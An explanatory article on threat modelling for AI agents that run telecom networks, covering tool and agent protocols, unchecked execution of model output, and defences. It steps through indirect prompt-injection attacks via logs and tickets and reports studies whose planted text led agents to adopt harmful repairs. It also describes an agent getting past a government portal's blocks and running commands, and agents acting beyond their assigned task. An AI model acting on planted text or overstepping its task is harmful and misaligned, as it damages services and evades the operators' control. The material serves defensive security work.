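# Threat modelling for AI agents in telecom networks: tools, agents and network interfaces

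## What an agent-run telecom network consists of

Threat modelling is a part of security engineering in which analysts work out what can go wrong with a system, who could cause it and how far the damage could spread, often before anyone has built the system. Telecom operators now have a new kind of system to model, because they are beginning to let AI agents read network data, call outside tools, pass tasks to other agents and change network settings. An agent here means software in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, usually by calling tools. A tool is any function or service that an agent can call to read data or change something.

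Agents in telecom networks act on physical infrastructure, under strict timing and safety constraints, and have to comply with regulation. GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, explains in its *AI Agents and Agentic Protocols for Telecom Networks Whitepaper* (2026) that these conditions differ from the ordinary software setting that much of the existing work on agents assumes. The agents also tend to work in groups of specialists. An analyst therefore has to understand the network, the agents, and the links by which the agents reach the network and one another.

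### The network underneath

According to *The shape of the system*, from the plain-language guide What the Spec, the drawings in the main 5G architecture standard all show the same four things: the device, the radio network, the core, and the outside data network the user wants to reach, such as the internet. The operator runs the radio network and the core.

The radio access network (RAN) consists of the base stations and the software that controls them. It carries data and signalling between phones and the rest of the network. According to Lagrange (2022), the core network moves data over long distances, connects to the internet and provides essential security functions. It also authenticates subscribers, manages their sessions (the connections that carry their phones' data) and applies policies, such as whose traffic gets priority when capacity runs short.

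A 5G core is mostly software. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (Ameur, Mekrache and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of network functions that communicate through standard web-style interfaces. One function tracks where phones are, another sets up their sessions, and another forwards the packets. The paper calls this design a natural integration point for AI agents, since software that can send a web request can, with the right permissions, trigger an action in a network function.

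Engineers usually manage base stations and network functions through the operations support systems (OSS), which handle monitoring, ticketing, configuration and repair. A failing base station raises an alarm in the monitoring system, a customer's complaint becomes a ticket, and an engineer reads both before making a change through the configuration system. Most of the agents that operators have in mind would sit in or near the OSS, where they would read some of these alarms and tickets and make some of the changes.

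People steer such agents with intents. An intent is a machine-readable statement of a desired outcome, which software translates into network settings. *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), a report by the NGMN Alliance, a group of mobile operators, gives the example "maintain 15 ms latency". The agent turns this into short-lived goals of its own, which change with network conditions. Nobody tells the agent which settings to change, which makes the method attractive but also means that an operator cannot list in advance every command the agent will issue.

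### How an agent works

A language model without tools can only suggest steps for the user to carry out (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). With tools, it can act without the user carrying out each step. The model still produces only text, but the software around it recognises some of that text as a tool call, carries out the call and feeds the result back to the model.

Suppose customers near a stadium report dropped calls, and an agent receives the ticket and must find the cause. It queries the telemetry store, which holds the network's measurements and logs, for the last hour's figures from nearby cells (a cell is the area that one set of antennas covers). One cell is carrying no traffic and its neighbours are overloaded. The agent then searches older tickets for the same site and finds that a technician replaced a power unit there that morning. It looks up the alarm code in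 the equipment vendor's documentation, finds a known fault with that unit, and writes its report. The agent chose these steps itself instead of following a script, and it would probably have looked elsewhere if the first query had shown healthy cells.

Ameur and colleagues write the loop down formally. At step t the agent has an observation oₜ, a memory mₜ and a goal G, and the model π picks an action:

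aₜ ~ π(aₜ | oₜ, mₜ, G)

The memory then takes in what has just happened:

mₜ₊₁ = U(mₜ, oₜ, aₜ)

The symbol ~ means that the model samples its action from a probability distribution, so the same inputs can lead to different actions on different runs. A tool call consists of a tool τ and the arguments u sent to it, and the tool's output τ(u) becomes part of the model's input for its next action.

The terms to the right of the bar are the useful part for a security analyst, because anyone who can alter the observation, the memory or the goal can alter the action. Observations come from tickets, logs and documents, many of them written by people the operator does not employ. Ameur and colleagues separate short-term memory, which holds recent events, from long-term memory, which can store past incidents, configuration changes and the outcomes of earlier repairs. A false record that enters long-term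 memory may still affect a decision months later.

### Two protocols: MCP and A2A

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, gives agents a common way to find and call tools and data sources. An AI application, the host, runs one or more clients, each connected to a server that provides access to a system such as a ticket database. The client requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the arguments it expects. The model chooses a tool, the client sends the call, and the server returns the result. The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and call them by itself. It recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call. It does require clients to treat a tool's annotations (its self-declared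 behaviour) as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The protocol does not cover what the application does with the returned data, according to the Model Context Protocol overview. In the current version, dated 28 July 2026, each request is self-contained and includes the client's identity, with the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can allow or refuse the call without reading the body. The maintainers report close to half a billion downloads a month across their main software kits in the release post from Model Context Protocol (2026).

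Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, is a protocol for handing work from one agent to another. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reduces it to four objects. An Agent Card is a small file, normally at a fixed web address, that gives an agent's identity and skills, the address for requests and how a caller must authenticate. A Task is a job with an identifier, a history and a state such as "working", "input required" or "completed". Messages carry text or data between the two sides, and an Artifact is whatever the task produces. A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so the caller sees its card and the progress of the task but not its tools, memory, model or plan. This makes it practical to combine agents from different suppliers, but it also means that a supervising agent cannot see through the protocol how the other agent reached its answer. Version 1.0 was frozen in March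 2026, and a month later the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* reported that more than 150 organizations supported A2A.

### Four kinds of interface

An operator may well use other protocols alongside MCP and A2A. The NGMN Alliance's report, published on 11 August 2026, sorts every connection in such a system into four types by function, regardless of protocol. These types give a useful overview of the system.

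The northbound interface connects people and business systems to the agents. Engineers use it to send objectives, constraints and approvals. NGMN's main concern here is that the operator should keep control of business priorities, risk tolerance and approval rules, though agents may break an intent into parts and recommend actions.

Agents talk to each other over the collaboration interface, for example through the A2A protocol. They exchange context, assign tasks, return results and escalate what they cannot resolve. NGMN wants agents to know one another's roles and to interact only within a permitted scope.

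The southbound interface connects agents to the systems and tools they call, through MCP or older programming interfaces. These are the OSS, network controllers, data platforms, automation scripts and digital twins, which are simulated copies of the network for trying out changes. NGMN asks for the most care at this interface. It wants any call that could affect service continuity, network stability or security to be validated beforehand, authorised, recorded and, where necessary, reversible.

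The management interface connects agents to the functions that register them, update them and keep the catalogue of what each agent can do. It is easy to overlook because no repair passes through it. NGMN wants the catalogue entries to be authenticated, current and auditable. Agents use these entries to choose which other agents to call, so a false entry could redirect work.

NGMN's map groups connections by what they do, so it doesn't show how far the other end should be trusted. A vendor's documentation server and the operator's own configuration system are both "southbound", although the operator controls only the configuration system. Southbound connections also carry data north, because the replies to commands contain measurements, ticket text and documents that the model reads. An analyst can start with the four connection types but still has to mark the trust boundaries separately.

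### How far operators have gone

Operators measure their progress towards autonomy on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5, set by TM Forum, an industry association of telecom companies. NGMN describes networks at Levels 2 and 3 as partially or conditionally autonomous. Software automates tasks within separate domains, AI assists with decisions, and humans remain "in the loop", at least to approve changes. At Level 4, agents run most operational processes under set policies, both within and across domains, and humans are "on the loop", handling exceptions. Level 5 networks deal with unforeseen situations and create new agents with little or no human involvement.

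NGMN places most operators at Level 2 or 3 today. Operators hope to reach Level 4 in selected scenarios over the next few years, beginning with bounded uses under human oversight. NGMN says the industry is only now moving from isolated proofs of concept towards operational deployments.

In TM Forum's undated article *How telcos are building safe environments for AI agents*, Lester Thomas of Vodafone says that the company has "MCP servers live in production, doing real work". He describes its use of multiple agents as a trial. Vodafone found that large agents fail because they cannot stay on track, so it gives bigger problems to several small agents that communicate through A2A. Its agents may use only MCP servers from an approved catalogue, and their calls to outside servers pass through a gateway that enforces and audits access rules.

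In October 2026 two American operators told Reuters how far they had automated their networks. AT&T uses automated systems to analyse trouble tickets for possible fixes and, in some cases, to make the repair. But its chief technology officer, Jeremy Legg, said that handing over entire networks to autonomous systems was still "years away", because complex problems require people. T-Mobile uses AI to adjust antennas automatically when a nearby site fails. Its technology chief, John Saw, said that during Winter Storm Fern in January the company's self-organising network restored coverage for roughly two thirds of customers in the first hour and nine in ten by the eighth.

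The storm figures show that operators already let software change live radio settings without waiting for a person. They can't be taken as results for AI agents, because self-organising networks are an older kind of automation that follows predefined rules and workflows. Reuters does not describe T-Mobile's system as running on language models, or specify what kind of software carries out AT&T's repairs. Letting a language model choose the change is new, and there is little public evidence of it in production. At least one large operator uses MCP for tool access in production, while cooperation between agents is mostly at the trial stage, as far as operators have said.

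### A fault-management system to work with

No operator has published a full design, so a small invented one is useful here. Its structure follows NGMN's fault-management scenario, in which a cross-domain agent receives a customer's ticket, delegates first to a RAN agent and then to a core agent, and resolves any conflict between the repairs they propose.

The invented operator runs four agents.

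| Agent | Tools | Effect on the network |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis agent | Telemetry store, ticket system, vendor-run knowledge base | None: all three tools are read-only |
| Supervisor agent | None | None directly: it only delegates |
| RAN agent | Change antenna tilt, change transmit power, change handover settings, restart a cell | Alters radio coverage |
| Core agent | Change traffic policy, move sessions to another packet-forwarding function | Alters subscribers' connections |

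The diagnosis agent investigates faults and reports to the supervisor, which decides what to do and assigns tasks to the RAN agent and the core agent. All tool calls use MCP and all delegation uses A2A. Customers and the operator's staff can open tickets through a web form. The telemetry store collects measurements and logs from base stations and network functions. An equipment vendor owns the knowledge base, writes its articles and hosts the server.

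In the stadium case, the diagnosis agent reports a dead cell with overloaded neighbours. The supervisor tells the RAN agent to widen the neighbours' coverage, and the RAN agent does this by changing their antenna tilt and transmit power. The supervisor also tells the core agent to lower the priority of video traffic in the area until a technician arrives.

This design differs from NGMN's scenario, where domain agents both investigate and repair, by giving one agent read-only access and the repair agents write-only access. According to the TM Forum article, two of Telenor Sweden's architects expect telecom systems to develop in roughly this direction, with a clear separation between services that can change things and services that can only see them. The split keeps dangerous permissions away from the agent that handles outside text, but it also means the RAN agent cannot check a diagnosis.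 That agent has only the information the supervisor gives it and, after each call, a report of whether the command succeeded.

At first, the operator has few other safeguards. Each agent has its own login, and the systems behind the write tools carry out any well-formed command that comes with a valid login. An engineer watches a dashboard and can stop any agent, but nobody approves individual changes. For this one job, the operator's network therefore runs much like a Level 4 network, with fewer protections than NGMN would want.

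### The vocabulary of threat modelling

Five terms are enough to start analysing this system.

An asset is something whose loss, exposure or corruption would hurt the operator or its customers. Examples include radio coverage around the stadium, subscribers' sessions, the personal details in tickets and the agents' logins. The accuracy of the telemetry store is also an asset, because every repair depends on it.

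Attacker capability means what an attacker can do at the start of an attack. Someone using the customer web form can only put text into a ticket. An employee of the vendor can rewrite a knowledge-base article. Someone who has stolen the RAN agent's login can restart cells without deceiving any model. Analysts state capabilities explicitly because a defence that stops the web-form user may be useless against someone with the stolen login. The outsider may also be an AI agent. AT&T told Reuters that it is working to verify whether third-party AI agents that ask for access to customer accounts really act for the customers.

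A system's attack surface is every point where an attacker can put something in or take something out. In a conventional ticket system, an analyst would examine the login page and form fields and check whether odd characters could break the database. When an agent reads the tickets, the meaning of the text also matters, because an ordinary sentence that is harmless to the database might change what the diagnosis agent reports. The attack surface in this example also includes log entries, knowledge-base articles, the tool descriptions that MCP servers supply, and the messages between agents.

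A trust boundary separates parts of a system that exchange data or requests but are trusted to different degrees. One lies between the operator and the vendor's server, and another between the public web form and the ticket system. A third lies between the diagnosis agent and the supervisor, and is harder to see on a network diagram because the same company owns both. The diagnosis agent reads text from strangers, and the supervisor can trigger the write tools. When the diagnosis agent sends the supervisor a report, conclusions drawn from untrusted text arrive as findings from another of the company's own agents.

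A threat model combines these into a written account of which assets matter, which attackers the operator means to withstand, how they could reach those assets, and what would stop them. In the example, one entry might begin with a person who can only file a ticket. The ticket's text leads the diagnosis agent to report a fault in a healthy cell. The supervisor accepts the report, and the RAN agent restarts the cell, cutting off service to everyone on it for some minutes. Each agent has stayed within its permissions. To judge how serious this threat is, the analyst would need to know how often such a ticket misleads the model and whether anything checks the resulting command before it reaches the base station.

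## When a model's output is executed without checks

The false ticket in the example above causes harm only when the restart tool executes the RAN agent's command. The tool checks that the command is well formed and the login is valid, then takes the cell off the air. It does not receive the ticket. If the diagnosis agent had misread an ordinary log and reached the same wrong conclusion, the same customers would have lost service in the same way, without an attacker.

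A GSMA white paper from June 2025 calls this weakness boundary collapse, meaning that the tooling around a model executes the model's output as if the model were an authority. The paper also names supply chain substitution, in which someone swaps a component the workflow relies on for a tampered one; privilege misconfiguration, in which an agent holds permissions its job does not need; and Adversarial Agent Injection, in which an attacker gets a hostile agent into the workflow. Substitution and injection introduce something harmful into the workflow, excessive permissions determine how far it can reach, and boundary collapse lets it take effect. *Agentic AI in Telecom*, a page on GSMA's current work, lists boundary collapse and Adversarial Agent Injection among the risks that the association's planned threat-modelling playbook should address.

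The white paper also holds that operators must treat the threat actor as internal to the workflow. Analysts usually place the attacker outside the system and ask how they get in. In the invented operator's network, though, the operator's own RAN agent carries out the harmful restart, under its own login and at its supervisor's request, so a defence that looks for intruders would find none. GSMA's claim works better as an assumption for the analyst, who takes each agent in turn, supposes that its next message is wrong or hostile for whatever reason, and asks what the next component would do with it. Taken literally, the claim goes too far, because it suggests that the model is plotting against the operator.

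### An exact definition

In the notation of the previous section, the model picks an action aₜ at step t. Write eₜ for the command that the network actually carries out, and W for the set of well-formed commands. Under boundary collapse,

eₜ = aₜ for every aₜ in W

A system with a working boundary has a gate g in between:

eₜ = aₜ if aₜ is in W and g(aₜ, sₜ) = 1; otherwise nothing happens

Here sₜ is information that the model did not supply, such as the live traffic on the cell, the task an engineer approved, or the engineer's yes or no. A gate must be able to refuse a well-formed command with a valid login, and its decision must depend on something besides the model's account of the situation. The invented operator's login check is not a gate in this sense, because all the RAN agent's commands, including the mistaken ones, carry the same valid login.

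In prompt injection, an attacker's text changes the model's output aₜ before the system executes it. If the result is a bad command, a gate can still block it, but a system with no gate can do harm even when nobody has injected anything.

Hallucination, where a model states something false without anyone misleading it, also changes only aₜ and none of the later steps. GSMA treated hallucination and manipulative prompts separately when it tested TelecomGPT, a language model for the telecom industry. GSMA's *Building Trust in Telecom AI* recommends checking critical facts against retrieved documents to reduce hallucination, and using filters to spot manipulative prompts and trigger a higher-level review. Both measures should reduce the number of bad outputs, but they don't change what a tool does with those that remain.

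An ordinary software bug is a departure from what the programmers intended. If the restart tool received a command for cell 14 and restarted cell 41, an engineer could reproduce the bug and correct the code. In boundary collapse, every program may be working as designed, but the design has no step at which a command can be refused. The two overlap if the design requires an approval and the code skips it, because that bug causes boundary collapse.

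### Three cases at the edge

Suppose the RAN agent should restart cell 41, which is dead, but writes 14 instead. Cell 14 exists, so the command is well formed and takes down a healthy cell. This fits the definition because, although the model made the error, it led to an outage only because nothing compared the command with the state of cell 14. The tool would have rejected a number that belongs to no cell, but format checks miss errors that look valid, and language models are good at producing text that looks valid.

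An ambiguous intent is harder to classify. Suppose an engineer writes "relieve congestion around the stadium". The supervisor could reasonably have the core agent lower the priority of video, move subscribers' sessions elsewhere, or do both. If it picks an interpretation the engineer would have rejected, each command may still be correct for that interpretation and within normal limits, so a gate that examines commands one at a time would pass them all. This is still a boundary collapse, because the system treats the model's interpretation as the engineer's decision, but it occurs when the intent becomes a plan, before any tool runs. The operator would have to put the check there, for instance by showing the engineer the proposed interpretation first.

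In the last case, the command is correct but goes beyond the task. The supervisor asks the RAN agent to widen the coverage of the neighbouring cells. The RAN agent does so, then also restarts the dead cell, which restores service. Nobody had authorised the restart, and on another day a technician might have been working on the equipment. This is also a boundary collapse, because the term concerns authority, not correctness. To stop such a command, a gate would have to check it against the assigned task, since the RAN agent's login allows restarts at any time. The case therefore also involves excessive permissions, which a later section covers.

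### Language models in charge of a core network

In *AgentxGCore*, Santana and Dias (2026) let language models manage part of a 5G core in a laboratory. They ran an open-source core in software containers, simulated between 21 and 89 users, and fed in traffic based on recordings of cloud gaming, live streaming and video on demand. A planner agent read the network's state and wrote a plan. An executor agent judged whether the plan was feasible and then called the tools through an MCP server. The agents could start and stop packet-forwarding functions and distribute users among them.

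The researchers gave the system three intents. The first was to keep the download traffic of each packet-forwarding function around 25 megabytes per second. The second was to add functions only as demand grew and never run more than three. The third was to stop any function that was underused and served nobody, while always leaving at least one running. A small neural network forecast the traffic ten seconds ahead so that the agents could prepare.

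Santana and Dias compared Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini. The two GPT models finished fastest but strayed from the traffic target, and the researchers took the models' speed as a sign that they were not using the tools enough. The larger model in each family struggled with this simple, continuous job. These larger models distributed users badly and created functions that did not shorten the delay, particularly when there were few users. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed close to the target. Nobody attacked the system, so the poor decisions came from the models and how they interpreted the intents.

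The paper also warns that an agent with full control of the network may repeatedly activate and deactivate network functions and interrupt users' sessions. The researchers drew this concern from their experiments but report no measurement of it. Their intents suggest how such a cycle could start. If the forecast shows rising traffic, the agents create a new function. It serves nobody for the first few seconds, so it becomes a candidate for shutdown under the third intent. If the agents stop it while the forecast is still high, they create it again. Every command in this cycle is well formed and serves one of the intents.

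The executor's feasibility check might break the cycle, but the executor is itself a language model, and nothing in the design as described can stop the tools from carrying out whatever it sends. The experiment is limited as evidence about live networks because it used one small test-bed and models from 2025, and it reported average time, traffic and delay without counting harmful commands. It does show that a model can manage a core network badly even when nobody misleads it, and that the choice of model matters.

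### The Australian portal

A more serious failure without an outside attacker happened in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website. The site publishes health statistics and is not a telecom network. The agent ran on an experimental model, for internal use only, that lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. OpenAI had asked it to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its models were supposed to answer such questions from published statistics.

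According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on documents tabled in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by Services Australia. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had blocked the agent, but the agent found a way around the blocks. It found how to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records.

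Nobody had told the agent to break in. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that the access was unauthorised, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it accidental at a parliamentary hearing covered in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. In terms of the three cases above, the agent went beyond its task, and unlike in the case of the restarted cell, this caused real trouble. OpenAI has since added network restrictions and monitoring, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), which suggests that the model's requests could previously reach the open internet with too few controls.

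The case is directly relevant to the invented operator's diagnosis agent, which the first section listed as harmless to the network because its tools are read-only. The Medicare portal's public page was also meant for reading statistics, but OpenAI's model used it to run commands. An interface's owner may intend it to be read-only, but the software behind it may permit more. The diagnosis agent is more tightly confined than OpenAI's model was, since it can reach the vendor's knowledge base only through an MCP tool. But if that tool passes free text to a badly secured server, a refused query could lead the operator's agent to break into the vendor's systems.

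An intrusion may also be hard to discover afterwards. OpenAI identified this one in August, in a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. The email said there was no evidence of access to credentials, but OpenAI's public statement later that month listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the email.

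### Security or safety?

One reason to include an agent's mistakes in a threat model, alongside attacks, is that both can harm the same assets. Customers lose service whether a forged ticket or a misread log caused the restart, and in both cases there was no check before execution. Such a check could not distinguish them, because both arrive as the same command from the same agent. An analyst who lists only attacks may therefore recommend better ticket filtering and leave the restart tool unchanged.

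A safety engineer could object that this work already belongs to safety engineering, which has long-established ways of listing hazards and estimating how often parts fail. Those methods assume that failures do not adapt. Security analysts cannot assume this, because an attacker who breaks a power unit can look for the backup and break that too. They therefore ask what a determined opponent could do and give less weight to how often it happens. Mixing the two approaches can produce bad decisions. For example, having three copies of an agent vote on each change may help against random errors, but a single forged ticket can mislead all three. A threat model that includes everything that could go wrong would also be too long to guide anybody.

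The objection is right about the methods, but agents weaken the assumption behind the division of labour. The agent at the Medicare portal tried something else after it was refused, behaving more like an intruder than a worn part. TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing* reports that Terje Jensen, a security officer at the operator Telenor, values AI models as software testers because they will try scenarios that a human would dismiss as impossible. An agent with write permissions might do the same on a live network. Attackers can also exploit accidental failures. If they learn that a core agent starts and stops functions when traffic hovers near a threshold, they can produce that traffic on purpose.

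The threat model should include failures in which an agent takes a harmful action that its tools allow. Each should be labelled with its cause, because testing can estimate how likely an agent is to misread a log, but the likelihood of a forged ticket depends on people's motives. Safety engineers can continue to handle power cuts and worn-out hardware.

### Denying every action by default

GSMA recommends denying every model-triggered action by default, so that a command runs only if a rule or a person has explicitly allowed it. At the invented operator, by contrast, every command runs unless an engineer watching the dashboard steps in. Denying by default blocks unapproved commands regardless of whether an accident or an attack caused them. It also blocks harmful commands that nobody thought to forbid, which matters when the agent chooses its own steps.

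The simplest check is to have a person approve every change. If the operator's agents propose 300 changes a day and an engineer needs two minutes to check each one, approvals take ten hours of work a day. An engineer who has seen hundreds of correct proposals in a row may also approve a wrong one. Some decisions leave no time for approval. The agents in the AgentxGCore experiment, for instance, worked from a forecast that reached only ten seconds ahead. Refusing a change isn't always safe either. A failed cell stays out of service while its repair waits for approval, and after a storm those minutes add up across thousands of sites.

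Operators will therefore want rules that allow some changes automatically. Fierce Network's *NGMN*, an email interview with two NGMN project leads, quotes the alliance's requirement that every agent have a provable identity and a tightly scoped role and hold no more privilege than it needs. These measures determine which agents may send which kinds of command, but not whether this particular restart is right at this moment. A rule that simply permits the RAN agent to restart cells would let the forged ticket through, so the operator would still have boundary collapse despite a policy of denial by default.

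A useful rule has to depend on the current state of the network. The operator might allow small changes of antenna tilt automatically, because they are easy to reverse. It might allow a restart only if the cell has carried no traffic for ten minutes, and at most once an hour at any site. All other requests would go to an engineer. The traffic condition would protect a healthy cell from both the forged ticket and the mistyped number, and a similar hourly limit on the core agent would slow any cycle of starting and stopping. However, somebody must write and maintain these conditions for every write tool. This brings back some of the work that operators were supposed to avoid by using intents instead of listing commands in advance.

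There is little evidence yet on how well operators could do this. TelecomTV reports that at a TM Forum hackathon in Dallas in October 2026, a team from Infosys demonstrated, in simulation, a system that stopped autonomous operations when they breached preset limits and passed the decision to a human. The report gives no figures for harmful actions stopped or good repairs delayed. It also cites a survey by TM Forum and IBM in which 72% of communications providers believed their AI capabilities were trustworthy, but 14% could produce evidence for it. An operator without such evidence has little basis for deciding which changes to exempt from approval.

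For tools that change the network, denying actions by default is still the better starting point, because the operator can relax it one action at a time as test results come in. The first exemptions should go to frequent, small and reversible changes, where delays are most disruptive and mistakes do the least harm. But each automatic rule relies on measurements. If the gate permits a restart because the telemetry store shows no traffic, anyone who can falsify that reading can get a healthy cell restarted, even when the gate works as designed.

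## Prompt injection through logs, tickets and other network data

Someone with no login to any of the operator's systems can still choose some of the words that the diagnosis agent reads, because the web form accepts whatever they type and servers copy parts of their requests into logs. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in such material so that an agent reads and acts on them. In a direct injection, the attacker sends instructions to the model directly. Outsiders can rarely do this with an operator's agents, but they constantly produce data about the network.

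### Why models mix up data and instructions

Conventional software keeps commands and data separate. When a well-built ticket system saves a complaint, it sends the command and the complaint to the database separately, so the database stores the complaint without trying to run it. A language model has a single input, the context window. The operator's standing instructions, the engineer's request, and the log lines and documents that tools return all enter it as one sequence of text. The model generates its output from all of this text, and nothing in that process ensures that only the operator's instructions can direct the agent.

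Developers try to restore the separation by tagging each part of the text with its role, such as user message or tool output, and training the model to give tool output no authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) traces successful attacks to models that misjudge these roles and treat text from a web page, for example, as an instruction from someone with more authority. The paper also cites earlier tests in which human testers, and attacks that adapted to the defence, succeeded close to 100% of the time against models with near-perfect scores on injection benchmarks. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice, but not as a hard security boundary.

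Forbidding the agent to follow any instruction it finds in data would not work either, because knowledge-base articles tell readers what to do and tickets are requests. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a more workable policy requires identifying the instructions in the data and deciding which to follow, and most current approaches are best-effort heuristics.

### From a login page to a restarted cell

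Suppose the invented operator's telemetry store also collects logs from the website where customers open tickets. An attack could then run as follows.

1. The attacker tries to log in with a "username" that is really a sentence. It blames dropped calls on a software fault in cell 14 and recommends a restart.
2. The login fails. The website logs the error together with the username, because engineers may need to know which accounts have trouble.
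3. The attacker files a ticket about dropped calls in the area, or waits for somebody else to file one.
4. The diagnosis agent receives the ticket and asks the telemetry store for recent errors. The log line enters the agent's observation alongside genuine measurements.
5. The model takes the sentence as evidence, or simply does what it recommends, and writes a report that names cell 14 and proposes the restart.

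The supervisor and the RAN agent then act on the report, as they did in the earlier example of the false ticket. That attack took fewer steps because the complaint itself contained the false claim, and filing it also started the investigation.

### Attacks on a model without tools

In May 2026, Pandey and Bhujang tested a simple version of this attack on a model that reads security logs but has no tools (*Poisoning the Watchtower*). The attacker can send traffic to a company's public servers but has no credentials or access to the internal network. The attacker knows that a language model will read the logs, but not how the company has prompted it. The attacker plants text in fields that servers record as received, such as the requested web address, the browser's user-agent string, domain-name queries and attempted usernames. The request that attempts the intrusion also carries the text meant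 to hide it, so delivering the text needs no extra step.

The researchers generated 200 synthetic log entries for each condition, 120 of which recorded attacks. They gave GPT-4o mini three tasks: labelling entries, summarising them and recommending a response. They tested four kinds of planted text. A direct override was an instruction to the model to ignore its existing instructions. Forged authority was a false statement that a security administrator had already cleared the entry. A forged ending was an imitation of the end of the log, followed by a harmless verdict. Disguised text was an instruction made to look like encoded data. Testing each task with each kind of text at four levels of defence gave 48 combinations.

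Direct overrides never led the model to label an attack as harmless, and the disguised text failed at every job. The other two kinds did far better:

| Defence | Forged authority: attacks labelled harmless | Forged ending: attacks hidden in summaries | Average over all texts and jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 26.6% |
| Tagged fields and a warning not to trust them | 15% | 75% | 17.3% |
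| Tags, warning and a keyword filter | 22% | 27% | 13.2% |
| Tags, warning and a fixed set of outputs | 33% | 38% | 11.8% |

The averages make the defences look more effective than they are, because they include the two kinds of text that hardly ever worked, which a real attacker would soon drop. Under the defence with the best average, the most effective text still succeeded 33% of the time against labelling, 38% against summaries and 20% against recommendations. Restricting a model to a fixed set of outputs does little once it has misread the entry, because the wrong answer is among the permitted ones.

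When the summaries failed, the model had usually left the attack out or played it down rather than declaring it harmless. These failures are hard to notice, and a monitor that looked only for an explicit "benign" would have missed nearly all of them.

The main rates are uncertain by about 7 to 9 percentage points, so small differences between the defences mean little. The results come from one small model, released in 2024, and from logs with no production traffic. Such results also go out of date quickly. A simulator that Pandey and Bhujang built from earlier research predicted that direct overrides would succeed against an undefended labeller 92% of the time, but none succeeded against the real model.

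### Attacks on agents that investigate faults

*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, reports attacks on agents that do have tools. The paper appeared online in August 2025 and at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. AIOps is the industry's name for using AI to run IT systems. The agents in the experiment investigate faults in cloud software, much as the diagnosis agent does for a mobile network.

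The attacker again has only public access and knows nothing about the agent. A program called AIOpsDoom explores the target's website and sends it malformed requests, with the planted text in every field it can safely change. The requests are meant to cause errors because developers tend to log the input that caused an error. The planted text gives a plausible cause for the errors and a matching repair that would weaken the system, rather than telling the agent to ignore its instructions. An agent assigned to explain the surge of errors then finds this explanation and repair in the logs.

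The researchers tested two agent designs, ReAct and Flash, each with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on three applications (a social network, a shop and a hotel-booking service). The agents could read logs, measurements and traces (records of a request's path through the software) and issue shell commands. More than 100 web errors within a minute triggered an alert that started the agent, and the attack itself produced enough errors to do this. The attacker tried to get the agent to make one of three harmful changes as a repair: adding a malicious software source, downgrading a program to a vulnerable version, or weakening a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations of design, model, application and repair five times.

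Over the 180 trials, the agents adopted the attacker's repair 90% of the time on average. GPT-4.1 adopted it 84% of the time and GPT-4o 96%. The rate was lowest for the hotel service, at 82%, because an outsider could insert text only into the web addresses in its traces, where the encoding garbled it. The researchers also had the most resistant agent inspect the system on a schedule, without any alert, and the attack still worked in 11 of 15 runs.

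These figures measure how often the agent settled on the attacker's repair, not how often an attacker took over a machine. A second language model judged whether the repairs matched, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 verdicts they checked by hand.

Ten stock injection phrases all failed on the easiest target, and the agent recognised the text as malicious in just over half of those runs. Together with the security log results, this suggests that the tested models had learned to reject text that openly gives them orders, and that an attacker does better with text that seems to be part of the task. Detectors also missed most of the false repairs. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 flagged none of them, and the research detector DataSentinel flagged 15%. Human reviewers may also struggle, because the agents often added true details that the attacker had not supplied,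 such as the exact server version.

### Masking what outsiders wrote

AIOpsShield, the defence that Pasquini and colleagues propose, replaces any text that outsiders could have written, rather than trying to recognise hostile text. Before deployment, the defender runs the attack program with a harmless marker string in place of the planted text, then searches the logs, measurements and traces for the marker. Outsiders can write to any field where the marker appears. The shield builds a template for each record with such a field, and from then on replaces the field's contents with a neutral name such as "User#12" before the agent sees them. The same input always gets the same name, so the agent can still tell that one user caused fifty errors.

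None of the attacks succeeded when the researchers repeated them with the shield in place. The shield had little effect on how well an agent handled ordinary faults. On 12 such faults, run three times each, the agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with the shield and 18 without it. But the shield misses any field that the marker never reached, and it may fail on records with no regular structure. It also doesn't protect against a malicious tool or a tampered document.

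Masking works here because text from outsiders, such as the username in a failed login, is of almost no use in diagnosing a software fault. In a trouble ticket, however, the customer's words are the evidence, and masking them would remove the information the agent needs.

For text that an agent has to read, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, suggest dividing every record into fields generated by the provider's systems and fields supplied by the client. The system would shorten the client's fields, mark them clearly as data, and never use their raw contents to group events. Their prototype applies the division only when it groups events, so the rest is untested. Labels of this kind also failed often in the security-log experiment, so shortening the client's fields and keeping their raw contents out of event grouping are the more promising parts.

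### Four attacks on operational data

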